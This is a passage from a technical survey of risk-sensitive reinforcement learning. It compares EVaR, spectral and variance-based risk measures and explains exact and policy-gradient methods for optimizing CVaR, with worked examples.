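EVaR(Z) = min over Q of E[Z] under Q, where KL(Q, P) ≤ −ln α.

CVaR limits ln(Q/P) to at most −ln α on every trajectory, while EVaR applies that limit only to its average under Q. EVaR therefore allows every Q that CVaR allows, so EVaR is never higher than CVaR at the same α. Like CVaR, EVaR equals the mean at α = 1 and approaches the worst case as α approaches 0.

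On the three routes at α = 0.2, the budget is −ln 0.2 = 1.609. If a route fails with probability p, the adversary can raise that probability to the q that solves

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = 1.609.

For Short, p is 0.1 and q is 0.865, which gives a mean of 100 − 200 × 0.865 = −73. For Middle, p is 0.05 and q is 0.728, which gives a mean of 70 − 100 × 0.728 ≈ −3. Long has only one outcome, so the adversary cannot change its mean.

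| Route | Highest chance of failure under CVaR | CVaR | Highest chance of failure under EVaR | EVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.5 | 0 | 0.865 | −73 |
| Middle | 0.25 | 45 | 0.728 | −3 |
| Long | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

When α is between 1/6 and 0.5, Middle is best under CVaR but Long is best under EVaR. Middle is best under EVaR only when α is between about 0.72 and 0.94. A designer who switches from one measure to the other must therefore choose α again.

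The gap can be far larger for very rare disasters. Suppose a policy returns 100 unless it crashes, which has a one-in-a-million chance and returns −1,000. At α = 0.2, CVaR is 99.99, because its adversary can raise the chance of a crash only fivefold. EVaR's adversary can raise that chance to about 15%, so EVaR is −61. Entropic risk at β = 0.02 is −309.

This sensitivity helps if the designer suspects the model understates rare disasters, but it requires a model that includes them. A sample of 10,000 episodes would almost certainly contain no crash, and all of these measures would then equal 100.

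### Where EVaR's limit fits better

Ni and Lai argue that EVaR is more natural than CVaR because machine learning already widely uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A better reason to prefer EVaR is that it handles small errors that recur over a long episode. Suppose each of 100 independent steps loses 1 with probability 0.5 in the model but 0.51 in reality. As with the 2% error discussed earlier, CVaR guarantees protection only if α is below 0.14, and at that level it guards against an average loss of about 58.

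The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two environments is only 0.0002 per step, or 0.02 for the whole episode. EVaR therefore covers the error at α = 0.98, where it allows for an average loss of about 51, the true average. CVaR's guarantee is so loose here because the very unlikely trajectory that loses at every step determines the required budget.

EVaR also keeps much of the computational convenience of entropic risk, because

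EVaR(Z) = max over β > 0 of { ERM(Z) + (ln α)/β }.

A planner can solve the entropic problem for many values of β and keep the policy with the highest total. This search also removes the dependence on reward scale, because the best β changes with the units. The total can have several peaks as β varies, so Petrik recommends trying a grid of values rather than using a search that only moves uphill. Ni and Lai instead update α at every step, but Petrik says this kind of decomposition finds the best policy only for VaR.

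The formula for EVaR comes from the Chernoff inequality, which bounds the probability of a low return by an average of exponentials. *RASR* (2022) describes EVaR as the tightest lower bound on VaR and CVaR that this inequality can give. As with CVaR, at most an α fraction of episodes return less than the EVaR, but this guarantee is even looser than CVaR's.

### Mixing several CVaR levels

A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of return quantiles in which a worse quantile never gets less weight than a better one. It is equivalent to a mixture of CVaRs at different levels, and the combination of the mean and CVaR discussed earlier is a simple case. A designer might use

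0.1 × CVaR at 0.05 + 0.4 × CVaR at 0.2 + 0.5 × the mean.

The adversary then multiplies the probability of each part of the distribution by a different factor: 4.5 for the worst 5% of episodes, 2.5 for the next 15% and 0.5 for the rest. The routes score 30, 47.5 and 40, so Middle ranks highest under this measure.

Spectral measures let a designer give extra weight to rare disasters without ignoring ordinary episodes. They are coherent, so the reward scale does not affect the choice of policy. But the designer has to set a curve of weights instead of one number, and spectral measures other than the mean and the worst case lack the simple Bellman equation of entropic risk. Distributional actor-critics learn the quantiles of the return, so they can apply the weights directly.

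### Why not penalize variance?

Subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean seems simpler:

E[Z] − c Var(Z).

Coraluppi and Marcus show that entropic risk is close to this formula, with c = β/2, when β is small. With larger penalties, the formula can rank policies absurdly. Petrik objects that variance also penalizes unusually good results. For example, a job that pays 40 or 100 with equal probability never pays less than a job that always pays 40. But its mean is 70 and its variance is 900, so at c = 0.05 it scores 70 − 0.05 × 900 = 25, while the job that always pays 40 scores 40.

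A variance penalty is equivalent to an adversary that is penalized for the squared change in its weights but may make those weights negative. In this example, it gives the payment of 40 a "probability" of 2 and the payment of 100 a "probability" of −1, so raising the payment of 100 can lower the score. Entropic risk never allows negative weights, so extra reward cannot lower its score at any β.

### How much data do they need?

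CVaR and entropic risk both belong to a family called optimized certainty equivalents:

max over w of { w + E[u(Z − w)] }.

The optimized certainty equivalent replaces the shortfall penalty in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula with a general utility function u. Setting u(t) to t/α for negative t and to 0 otherwise gives CVaR, while u(t) = (1 − e^(−βt))/β gives entropic risk. Setting u(t) to minus infinity for negative t and to 0 otherwise gives the worst case.

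*On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* analyzes the nested versions for an agent that can sample any state and action from a simulator. For CVaR, its bound on the number of samples grows as 1/α² and as a power of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). For entropic risk, the bound includes the factor

(e^(β/(1 − γ)) − 1)².

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.95, this factor is about 41 at β = 0.1 and 485 million at β = 0.5. The paper also cites a lower bound that grows exponentially with the horizon, so no algorithm can avoid this growth. *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the exponential amplification of rewards.

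The comparison is somewhat unfair to entropic risk. When the factor is large, it is close to 1/α², where α = e^(−β/(1 − γ)). In the second case α is about 0.00005, and CVaR would also need an enormous sample at that level. A fixed β requires more samples as the possible return grows, so a designer should lower β for longer tasks.

No finite number of samples is enough to estimate the worst-case return. Suppose an action leads to a good state with probability p and otherwise to a bad one. If p = 1, the worst case is the good state, but if p is even slightly below 1, it is the bad state. However many times in a row the action has led to the good state, p could still be slightly below 1. CVaR at a fixed α differs only slightly between these two cases.

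*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies nested entropic risk when a simulator is available, and *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) studies it when learning from a fixed dataset. For static objectives, *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2024) covers the whole family of optimized certainty equivalents by adding one number to the state and solving the resulting problem with standard methods.

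### Choosing a measure

| Measure | Limit on the adversary | Best policy can ignore past rewards | Reward scale affects the choice | Reaches mean and worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | Cap on each trajectory's multiplier | No | No | Yes |
| Spectral | Average of several such caps | No | No | Depends on the weights |
| Entropic risk | Kullback–Leibler penalty | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EVaR | Kullback–Leibler budget | Yes | No | Yes |
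| Mean minus variance | Squared penalty, negative weights allowed | No | Yes | Mean only |

CVaR's parameter is the easiest to explain, since it is the share of episodes, starting from the worst, to average. EVaR is a reasonable alternative for planning with a model that may have many small errors, if the designer accounts for its greater caution when choosing α. Entropic risk makes most sense when the reward scale is fixed and computation is the main obstacle.

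A designer can also use entropic risk to find candidate policies and CVaR to choose among them. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (Marthe, Bounan and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for known MDPs with a fixed number of steps. As β varies, the best entropic policy stays the same over intervals, and there are only finitely many such policies. The algorithm uses the gap between the best and second-best actions to calculate how far β can move before the policy might change, so it can skip most values of β. The planner then computes the CVaR of each policy and keeps the one with the best CVaR.

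The test problem was a shop that orders stock for ten periods with random demand. The algorithm found 20 policies, and the table gives the CVaR each method achieved.

| Method | CVaR, α = 0.05 | CVaR, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropic policies, chosen by CVaR | 32.54 | 35.56 |
| Entropic policies, chosen by EVaR | 32.28 | 35.46 |
| Highest mean | 31.45 | 34.68 |
| Nested risk | 30.00 | 33.80 |

Choosing by CVaR instead of EVaR made a difference of less than 1%, so EVaR was a good substitute here. The nested policy had a lower CVaR than the policy that ignored risk.

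The candidate policies are limited, however, because none of them responds to past rewards. Marthe and colleagues measured the effect of this limitation on a different goal, minimizing the chance that the total return falls below a quarter of the best achievable mean. Under the policy with the highest mean, this chance was about 11 in 100,000. The best entropic policy reduced it to 1.3 in 100,000, and a policy that also tracked the reward so far reduced it to 0.06 in 100,000. They note that the gap can be negligible in tasks where rewards are rare, since there is little past reward to track.

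## Can the CVaR-optimal policy be computed exactly?

For a small problem with a known model, a planner can find the best policy for static CVaR to any desired accuracy by adding the reward so far to the state. Another method adds a running risk level instead, but it can output a CVaR that no policy achieves. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved this in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, after researchers had generally accepted for years that the method also found the best policy.

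Both methods try to restore the Bellman equation that static CVaR lacks. Nested CVaR already has one, so it works with Q-learning, which learns the value of each action in each state from experience. *Adaptive Finite-Budget Training for CVaR Risk-Aware Q-Learning* (Wu, Lei and Huang, 2026) applies this combination to Bitcoin trading.

### Tracking the remaining target

The primal method, from Bäuerle and Ott's *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (2011), starts from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. For a fixed threshold w, the best policy minimizes the expected shortfall, E[(w − Z)⁺]. The shortfall depends on the whole return, so the planner extends the state with a number b, the amount that the rest of the episode must return to reach w.

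At the start, b equals w. After a reward r, the new target is (b − r)/γ, where dividing by γ allows for the discounting of later rewards. The smallest expected shortfall from state s is then

U(s, b) = min over a of γE[ U(s′, (b − r)/γ) ],

and at the end of the episode U(s, b) = (b)⁺. The last step is to choose the w that maximizes w − U(s₀, w)/α, where s₀ is the starting state. *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes with Long-Run CVaR Criterion* (2022) describes this as an ordinary MDP inside a search over one number. The policy doesn't need to randomize, as *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) notes for the same construction.

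Take the robot that earns 0 or 30 in the morning and then chooses between a safe job that pays 20 and a gamble on 0 or 50. At α = 0.5 and without discounting, the method gives:

| w | After earning 0 | After earning 30 | w − 2 × expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Safe job | Safe job | 20 |
| 50 | Gamble | Safe job | 25 |
| 80 | Gamble | Gamble | 0 |

At w = 50, a robot that has earned nothing still needs 50. The safe job would leave it 30 short, and the gamble would leave it 25 short on average, so it gambles. The score of 25 is the best achievable CVaR.

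For any single policy, the score has one peak as w varies, but here the policy changes with w. The score stays at 20 for every w from 20 to 40 before rising to 25, so a search over w that only moves uphill could stop on the plateau.

The main drawback is that b can take any value in a range that depends on the rewards. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) calls the computation intractable for this reason.

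### Tracking the risk level

The dual method starts from the adversary instead. It adds a running risk level y to the state, equal to 1 divided by the adversary's remaining budget. If the adversary multiplies the probability of the next state s′ by ξ(s′), the risk level there becomes yξ(s′). When no atom of the return distribution straddles the threshold, y is the probability, given the episode so far, that its return will fall in the worst α fraction.

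Pflug and Pichler showed how to calculate a fixed policy's CVaR one step at a time with these levels. Chow and colleagues added a maximum over actions to find the best policy. For returns, their recursion is

V(s, y) = max over a, min over ξ of Σ P(s′ | s, a) ξ(s′) { r + γV(s′, yξ(s′)) }

where 0 ≤ ξ(s′) ≤ 1/y and the new probabilities P(s′ | s, a)ξ(s′) sum to 1.

Their value iteration starts from a guess for V and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Because y is continuous, they store values at a grid of levels and interpolate yV linearly between grid points.

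The method is attractive because risk levels always lie between 0 and 1, whatever the rewards are, and because one run appeared to give the best policy for every starting state and every α. Chow and colleagues claimed to have proved it optimal, and others extended it to unknown models and used it to plan the motion of automated vehicles.

### A reported value of 4 when the best is 0

The counterexample from Hau and colleagues has only one decision. An episode starts in state A or state B with equal probability, and α is 0.5. In A, the agent can bet or pass. Betting gives a reward of −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 otherwise, and passing gives 0. In B, the agent always receives 10.

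If the agent passes, the worst half of episodes are those that start in A, so CVaR is 0. If it bets, a fifth of all episodes return −50, and episodes with a return of 10 fill the rest of the worst half. CVaR is then

(0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10) / 0.5 = −14.

The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0, from passing.

With a budget of 2, the adversary can give A any probability ζ from 0 to 1. The running risk level in A happens to equal ζ, and the adversary uses its remaining budget to change the odds of the bet. The table gives the resulting mean return.

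| Probability ζ of A | If the agent bets | If the agent passes | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.5 | −5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 22 | 2 | 22 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Lowest value over all ζ | −14 | 0 | 4 |

CVaR takes the lowest value in each policy's column, and the better of these is 0. The dual method first takes the better action at each ζ and then looks for the lowest result, which is 4. It has exchanged the order of a maximum and a minimum:

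max over policies, min over ζ ≤ min over ζ, max over policies.

The right-hand side lets the agent choose its action after seeing the adversary's ζ. The agent bets if the adversary always starts the episode in A, and passes if A is less likely. A real policy has to commit to one of these actions before the adversary chooses ζ. The error is in the equation itself, so a finer grid of risk levels can't remove it.

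Unlike in many games, acting at random cannot close this gap, because the adversary can also make unlucky action choices more likely. The CVaR of a random mixture of policies is never higher than that of the best policy in the mixture.

Pflug and Pichler's calculation remains correct for a fixed policy, because there is no maximum to exchange. Hau and colleagues suspect this is why the error went unnoticed.

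### When the chosen policy is wrong too

In a further example with three actions, Hau and colleagues show that the dual method can also choose the wrong policy. At α = 0.5, it reports a CVaR of 100 for a policy whose true CVaR is 0, although another policy achieves 50. The following returns reproduce those values, again with A and B equally likely:

- In A, a big bet pays −600 with probability 0.25 and 600 otherwise.
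- In A, a small bet pays −100 or 300 with equal probability.
- In A, passing pays 0.
- In B, the agent always receives 200.

At the risk level the method reaches in A, passing ties with the big bet, and the method never chooses the small bet, even though it is the best option. The loss has no upper limit. Raising the stakes of the big bet from 600 to 1,000 lowers its true CVaR to −100, but the method still reports 100. Hau and colleagues show that such errors can occur at any α strictly between 0 and 1.

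Godbout and Durand explain where the extra value comes from in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, for policies that choose actions from the current state and the running risk level. The recursion's value is never below the policy's true CVaR, because step-by-step attacks multiply out to a permitted attack on whole trajectories. The value is above the true CVaR if the recursion cannot represent any of the best attacks on whole trajectories.

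An attack on trajectories determines the risk level the agent should have after each history. The recursion can represent the attack only if the policy would take the same actions at those levels as it takes in the actual episodes. In the three-action example, one policy passes in A at levels up to 0.5 and makes the big bet at higher levels. Starting from α = 0.5, it reaches A at level 0.5 and passes.

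The worst half of its episodes are then those that start in A, so the best attack requires a level of 1 in A. But the policy makes the big bet at level 1, so the recursion never evaluates the action of passing against this attack and returns 100 instead of 0.

The reported value is exact for any policy that ignores the risk level, because this conflict cannot arise. It is also exact for some policies that use the risk level. Godbout and Durand leave open whether one can identify these policies without first computing the best attack on whole trajectories.

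They also prove that, in some problems, no single policy based on the running risk level is best for every starting α. The three-action example shows why:

| Starting α | Best action in A | CVaR | Risk level in A | Remaining target in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Pass | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Small bet | 50 | 0.5 | 200 |
| 0.75 | Big bet | 133 | 0.5 | 600 |

The agent reaches A at the same risk level in all three cases but needs a different action in each. Godbout and Durand conclude that designers should train a separate policy for each target level. But a single policy can take the right action in each case if it uses the primal method's remaining target, which differs between the three (last column). This matters for neural networks that take a risk level as input.

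### What remains of the robustness guarantee

The equivalence between CVaR and an adversary with a limited budget still holds, because it concerns a fixed policy. But planning against that adversary state by state fails, because it treats the adversary's move as already known when the agent acts.

In the two-action example, an environment where every episode starts in A is within a budget of 2, and an agent that passes earns 0 there. The dual value of 4 therefore doesn't guarantee a mean return of at least 4 in every environment within that budget. A designer who wants such a guarantee should calculate the finished policy's CVaR separately.

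### Why VaR is different

A similar decomposition does find the best policy for VaR. A policy's VaR at level α is at least z if its return falls below z with probability at most α. The planner can divide this allowed probability among the possible next states, permitting a higher chance of falling below z in some than in others. For a given division, it chooses the best action in each state separately. Both choices maximize VaR, so their order does not matter.

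Decomposition works less well for EVaR than for CVaR. Hau and colleagues show that the EVaR decomposition proposed by Ni and Lai can be wrong even for a fixed policy. In their example, the return is 1 or 0 with equal probability and α is 0.75. The decomposition gives 1/3, which is the CVaR, but the true EVaR is about 0.14. Hau and colleagues derive a correct version for evaluating a fixed policy, but it still fails to find the best policy.

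### Making the primal method practical

The primal recursion remains correct but is awkward to use. It contains no reward until the end of the episode, when the shortfall is counted, so a learner gets little guidance before then. If the task has no end, setting U to 0 everywhere also satisfies the recursion. Muni and colleagues prove that this useless solution is the only bounded one, so value iteration that starts from zero stays there.

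Their remedy is to measure how much the future return reduces the shortfall:

W(s, b) = max over policies of E[ (b)⁺ − (b − Z)⁺ ].

This quantity satisfies

W(s, b) = max over a of { (b)⁺ − (b − r)⁺ + γE[ W(s′, (b − r)/γ) ] }.

The first two terms act as a reward at every step. A positive reward earns credit for the part of the target that it covers, and nothing beyond that. In the example with w = 50, the robot gets credit for 30 as soon as it earns 30 in the morning, and the safe job adds the remaining 20. The best CVaR is the maximum over w of

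w − (w)⁺/α + W(s₀, w)/α.

W is bounded, and value iteration converges to it from any bounded starting guess. If no reward exceeds r_max in absolute value, the planner can ignore targets outside the range ±r_max/(1 − γ).

Muni and colleagues then divide this range into a grid with spacing Δ. If every reward is zero or negative, which a designer can arrange by subtracting a constant, always rounding the target up gives a lower bound on the best CVaR. Rounding it down gives an upper bound. Each is off by at most

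γΔ / ((1 − γ)α).

At γ = 0.95 and α = 0.1, this is 190Δ. With rewards between −1 and 0, returns range from −20 to 0, so only targets in that range matter. Guaranteeing an error of at most 1 then takes about 3,800 targets per state. The lower bound never exceeds the true CVaR of the policy it produces, whereas the dual method can overestimate the CVaR of its policy.

A Q-learning version works without a known model. Each observed transition updates the values for all targets at once, because the reward determines how any target would have changed. The method converges if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the updates shrink at a suitable rate.

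Muni and colleagues tested both versions in a gridworld where each step costs 1 and entering a crater costs 10. They used 5,000 targets and ten training runs. One run covers every risk level, since only the final search over w depends on α. As α fell from 1 to 0.01, the policies entered fewer craters. The two versions agreed closely except for α between 0.5 and 0.6, where the best policy switches from a corridor near the craters to a longer route. All the experiments used tables of values, so they do not show how well the method works with neural networks.

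Other exact methods cover different settings. Muni and colleagues describe a recursion by Kim and Min (2026) that tracks a tail value and a tail probability, but it works only for tasks with a fixed number of steps. *Risk-aware Stochastic Shortest Path* (2022) gives two provably correct algorithms for reaching a goal at low cost, one using linear programming and the other value iteration. In its experiments, they were feasible on moderately complex problems.

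Exact computation may not be possible in some problems without discounting or a fixed length. *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes* (2023) shows this for problems where integer rewards add up until the agent reaches a goal. Deciding whether any policy's CVaR can pass a given threshold is then at least as hard as the Positivity problem, which is to decide whether a sequence defined by a linear recurrence ever becomes negative and had been open for decades. The result does not rule out close approximations.

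### Measuring the tail of single steps

*Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) avoids tracking past rewards by changing the objective to the CVaR of a single step's cost, measured once an indefinitely running system has settled down. This objective suits an operator who cares how often costly days occur and how costly they are. It does not distinguish ten bad days in a row from ten scattered ones, whereas the CVaR of a month's total cost could.

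For a fixed w, the planner can score each step separately and needs only the original state. But w has to be the VaR of the policy's own rewards, which changes whenever the policy does. A natural approach is to improve the policy for the current w, recalculate w, and repeat. This can get stuck, as happens if the delivery robot chooses a route every day with α = 0.2:

| Current route | Its VaR, used as w | Score of Short | Score of Middle | Score of Long |
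|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 100 | 0 | −75 | −200 |
| Middle | 70 | −15 | 45 | −80 |
| Long | 40 | −30 | 22.5 | 40 |

Each route has the highest score at its own VaR, so the robot keeps whichever route it started with, even though Middle has the best CVaR. Wang, Cao and colleagues note that earlier work gives a global algorithm for when the planner knows the transition probabilities and cost distributions.

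Their own method needs neither. It learns from one continuous run, updating estimates of VaR, the action values and the policy after every step. They prove that the policy converges to a local optimum if it comes close enough to one late in training and if the best action in each state is strictly better than the others. In tests on machine replacement and energy storage, it came closer on average to the best CVaR than RED, an earlier method, and its preferred actions changed less often.

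## How do policy-gradient methods learn from the worst episodes?

Exact methods need a value for every combination of state and remaining target, which is impractical when the state is a camera image or the position of many joints. Policy-gradient methods instead represent the policy as a function with adjustable parameters θ, usually a neural network. They run a batch of episodes, then move θ a small step in the direction that should raise the objective. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor derived this direction for CVaR in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (2014). Newer methods still start from their formula, but it uses only the worst episodes, so learning needs a lot of data and can stop altogether.

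### The CVaR policy gradient

For the mean return, the gradient is

∇E[Z] = E[(Z − b) G], where G = Σ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ).

Moving θ along the score function G makes the actions in that episode more likely. The update therefore raises the probability of actions from episodes that return more than b and lowers it for actions from episodes that return less. The baseline b can be any constant because G averages to zero.

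For CVaR, let q be the VaR and f the probability density of the return. CVaR is then

(1/α) ∫ z f(z) dz, over all z ≤ q.

A change in θ affects this integral by changing the density inside the tail and by moving the threshold:

∇CVaR = (1/α) { ∫ z ∇f(z) dz + q f(q) ∇q }.

The tail always contains a probability of α, so any probability that the first change adds to it, the second must remove:

∫ ∇f(z) dz + f(q) ∇q = 0.

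Substituting this into the previous line gives (1/α) ∫ (z − q) ∇f(z) dz. The same argument works for whole trajectories. Their probabilities depend on θ only through the policy's choice of actions, so the result is

∇CVaR = E[(Z − q) G | Z ≤ q].

The learner can estimate this without knowing the transition probabilities:

1. Run N episodes with the current policy.
2. Sort the returns and take number αN from the bottom, rounded up, as the estimate of q.
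3. For each episode with a return of at most q, multiply Z − q by G.
4. Add up the results, divide by αN, and move θ a small step in that direction.
5. Repeat with new episodes.

The update uses only episodes with returns at or below the threshold q. Z − q is never positive in these episodes, so the update can only discourage the actions taken, in proportion to the shortfall.

Unlike b, the baseline q is required. Suppose returns are normally distributed with mean θ and standard deviation 1, and α = 0.5. CVaR then rises one-for-one with θ, so its gradient is 1. Without the baseline, the gradient estimate averages 1 − 0.8θ, which is −3 at θ = 5. The tail episodes then have positive returns, so the update makes them more likely. Tamar and colleagues use this example to show that the error can be arbitrarily large, although they print the opposite sign for θ.

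They also prove that the method converges to a local optimum if the returns have a continuous distribution and the batches grow slowly. The batches must grow because the estimate of q is biased, and the bias shrinks as 1/√N.

They tested this on Tetris, with a score of 1 for clearing one line and 16 for clearing four at once. Starting from a partly trained policy, they compared CVaR at α = 0.05 with the ordinary objective. The CVaR policy had a lower average score but a higher CVaR. It was less likely to build deep wells, which are narrow gaps that can bring a large score when a piece fills them but make the stack higher until then.

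### The cost of using only the tail

The Tetris experiment used 1,000 games per update, but only 50 contributed to each gradient. An ordinary policy gradient would have used all 1,000, and getting 1,000 contributing games at α = 0.05 would take 20,000 games. To learn from fewer games, Tamar and colleagues used importance sampling, in which a modified simulator produces bad episodes more often and the learner gives them less weight to compensate. At α = 0.01 with 200 games per update, training converged more than twice as fast with this method.

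Part of the cost is unavoidable for any algorithm that learns by running episodes in the original environment. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, measure it by regret, the gap between the best achievable CVaR and the CVaR of the policy in use, added up over K episodes. For a single decision among A actions, with returns between 0 and 1 and α below 0.5, every algorithm faces some problem in which its expected regret is at least

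(1/(24e)) √((A − 1)K/α)

once K is large enough. In an MDP with S states, S(A − 1) replaces A − 1. Reducing α from 0.2 to 0.05 doubles this bound. Keeping the average regret per episode the same then takes four times as many episodes, in line with the shrinking share of episodes in the tail.

The proof compares two actions that are hard to tell apart but have very different CVaRs. At α = 0.05, an action that succeeds 95% of the time has a CVaR of 0, and one that succeeds 96% of the time has a CVaR of 0.2. Telling them apart at 5% significance and 80% power takes about 6,700 trials of each. It takes only about 90 trials of each to tell apart actions that succeed 50% and 70% of the time, whose mean returns also differ by 0.2.

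Wang, Kallus and Sun also give algorithms that come close to the bound. For a single decision, the regret grows as 1/√α for any distribution of returns. For MDPs, they prove this rate only when returns are continuously distributed, and otherwise prove only a rate of 1/α. These algorithms use tables and track the remaining target, so the guarantees do not apply to policy gradients with neural networks.

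### When the worst episodes are all equally bad

If every episode in the tail has the same return, every shortfall is zero and so is the gradient. The saturation described earlier therefore affects training too. At α = 0.05, if a robot's failures are all equally bad, the gradient provides no signal to fail less often until failures drop below 5% of episodes.

Tamar and colleagues noted that a designer can add a little noise to discrete returns to satisfy their theory, and they saw no problem in Tetris. But in a flat tail, a little noise produces only a correspondingly small gradient. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how serious the problem can be. If a share β of episodes has the same lowest return and β is greater than α, the probability that training escapes within n updates is at most

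n e^(−2N(β − α)²).

With β = 0.25, α = 0.05 and 400 episodes per update, the probability of escaping within a million updates is less than one in ten million. Larger batches make escape less likely, because escape requires a batch with unusually few failures.

They call the result "blindness to success". The agent may already be using a better strategy in some episodes, but the learner discards those episodes because they are outside the tail. The gradient is still correct, since CVaR does not depend on how good the discarded episodes are, but the agent cannot learn to improve if the remaining episodes contain no information about how to do so.

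Their Guarded Maze shows this happening. Reaching the target earns 16 points, and each step deducts 1, up to a total of 32. The short path crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard takes an average of 32 points. Crossing loses only 6.4 points on average, so the short path has the best mean return. In the worst 5% of crossings, however, the guard takes about 76 points on average, so even wandering until time runs out has a better CVaR than the short path. The long path avoids the guard and has the best CVaR.

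With the standard CVaR gradient at α = 0.05, the agent took the long path in up to half the episodes in a batch, but none of these episodes was ever among the worst 5%. In most updates, all the worst episodes had a return of −32, and the agent never learned to prefer the long path.

### Scheduling caution and sampling hard conditions

Greenberg and colleagues' remedy, CeSoR, has two parts. The first is a schedule for the risk level. At update m of M, the learner uses

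α′ = max{ α, 1 − (1 − α) m/(0.8M) }.

Training therefore begins by optimizing the mean return and reaches the target level after 80% of the updates. For α = 0.05, the level halfway through training is about 0.41. Successful episodes contribute to the gradient early on, so learning can continue even when the worst episodes all have the same return.

The second part changes which episodes the agent trains on. It requires control over some conditions of the environment, such as how often the guard appears and how much the guard demands. After each batch, a sampler makes the conditions that led to the worst returns more common in the next batch. This is the cross-entropy method, a standard technique for sampling rare events. A fifth of the episodes still come from the original distribution, in case different conditions become dangerous as the policy changes.

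To correct for the altered conditions, the learner weights each episode by its original probability divided by its new one. If the sampler raises the chance of a guard from 20% to 40%, episodes with a guard get a weight of 0.5 and the others 1.33. An ideal sampler would draw only tail episodes, in the same proportions as under the best attack by CVaR's adversary. Greenberg and colleagues prove that this would cut the variance of the gradient by a factor of at least 1/α, which makes up for the episodes that the standard method wastes. A real sampler reduces the variance less because it can only approximate the tail.

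In the maze, the agent needed both the schedule and the sampler to learn the long path. With only the schedule, it learned the short path while the objective was close to the mean and did not switch later. With only the sampler, it got stuck, as it did with the standard method. Greenberg and colleagues explain that the sampler keeps the policy cautious while α′ is high. Exact weights would cancel this effect on average, but theirs are limited to between 0.2 and 5, which may leave some extra caution.

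Two other tasks gave similar results. In a driving game, the agent had to follow an erratic car that braked hard in 0.2% of its moves. At α = 0.01, only 4 of the 400 episodes in each batch were in the tail. CeSoR improved CVaR by 28% over the baselines and avoided the rare accidents that the ordinary policy had. The standard CVaR gradient did worse on CVaR, its own objective, than the ordinary policy gradient.

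The other task was to allocate servers to handle user requests, which occasionally surged. The standard CVaR policy ran eight servers all the time, while CeSoR's policy ran five and added more during surges. CeSoR's policy had a better CVaR and a better mean. This means that much of the standard policy's caution came from a failure in training and wasn't required by the objective.

### Mixing in an ordinary policy

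CeSoR needs a simulator or data collection that the designer can adjust. Newer methods, published from 2024 to 2026, drop this requirement. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, start from the idea that an agent often needs to be cautious in only a few states. A driver on an empty highway, for example, can drive the same way whether or not they are risk-averse. Their policy is

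π(a | s) = c(s) π′(a | s) + (1 − c(s)) πₙ(a | s),

where πₙ aims for the highest mean and learns from every episode collected so far. The CVaR gradient trains only the adjustable policy π′ and the weight c(s), which sets how often π′ takes over. Since πₙ soon learns to succeed at the task, fewer episodes end in the same failure, and the tail is less likely to be flat.

They tested it on a maze where each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 10, and one cell on the short path adds a random reward with a standard deviation of 30. At α = 0.1 and with 50 episodes per update, the standard gradient failed. The mixture learned to use π′ mainly near the start, where the two paths separate. But the mixture had a large advantage, because in this task πₙ was the exact solution to the ordinary problem, computed in advance.

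In the other tasks, πₙ had to learn during training. LunarLander simulates a spacecraft landing, and touching down on the right added random reward. The mixture's return was similar to an ordinary policy's, but it landed on the left more often. Two simulated running robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, learned to move away from a region with noisy rewards when trained with the mixture, but stayed near the starting point when trained with the standard gradient. On a simpler balancing task, the standard gradient was enough to learn a cautious policy without the mixture. Luo and colleagues leave open how well the mixture works when caution is necessary in most states.

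### Giving every episode some credit

Two other remedies change the reward at each step so that all episodes contribute. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, describe both and compare them with their own method.

Return capping, which Mead and colleagues proposed in 2025, fixes the threshold w in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula at the VaR of the best CVaR policy. Maximizing CVaR then amounts to maximizing the mean of min(Z, w), the return with everything above w cut off. If kₜ is the total reward after step t, the new reward for that step is

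min(kₜ, w) − min(kₜ₋₁, w).

Without discounting, this is the same credit that Muni and colleagues use in their exact method.

Capping returns at w also fixes the flat tail, because w does not depend on the current policy. In Luo and Delage's version of the maze, an agent that never reaches the goal returns −100. If most episodes fail this way, the standard method's threshold is also −100, so no episode falls below it. With w = 0, every failure falls short by 100. However, the right value of w depends on the policy the learner is trying to find. If w is too high, the objective becomes the mean, and if it is too low, raising returns above w does not improve the objective. Luo and Delage knew the right value for the maze but had to try several in the other tasks.

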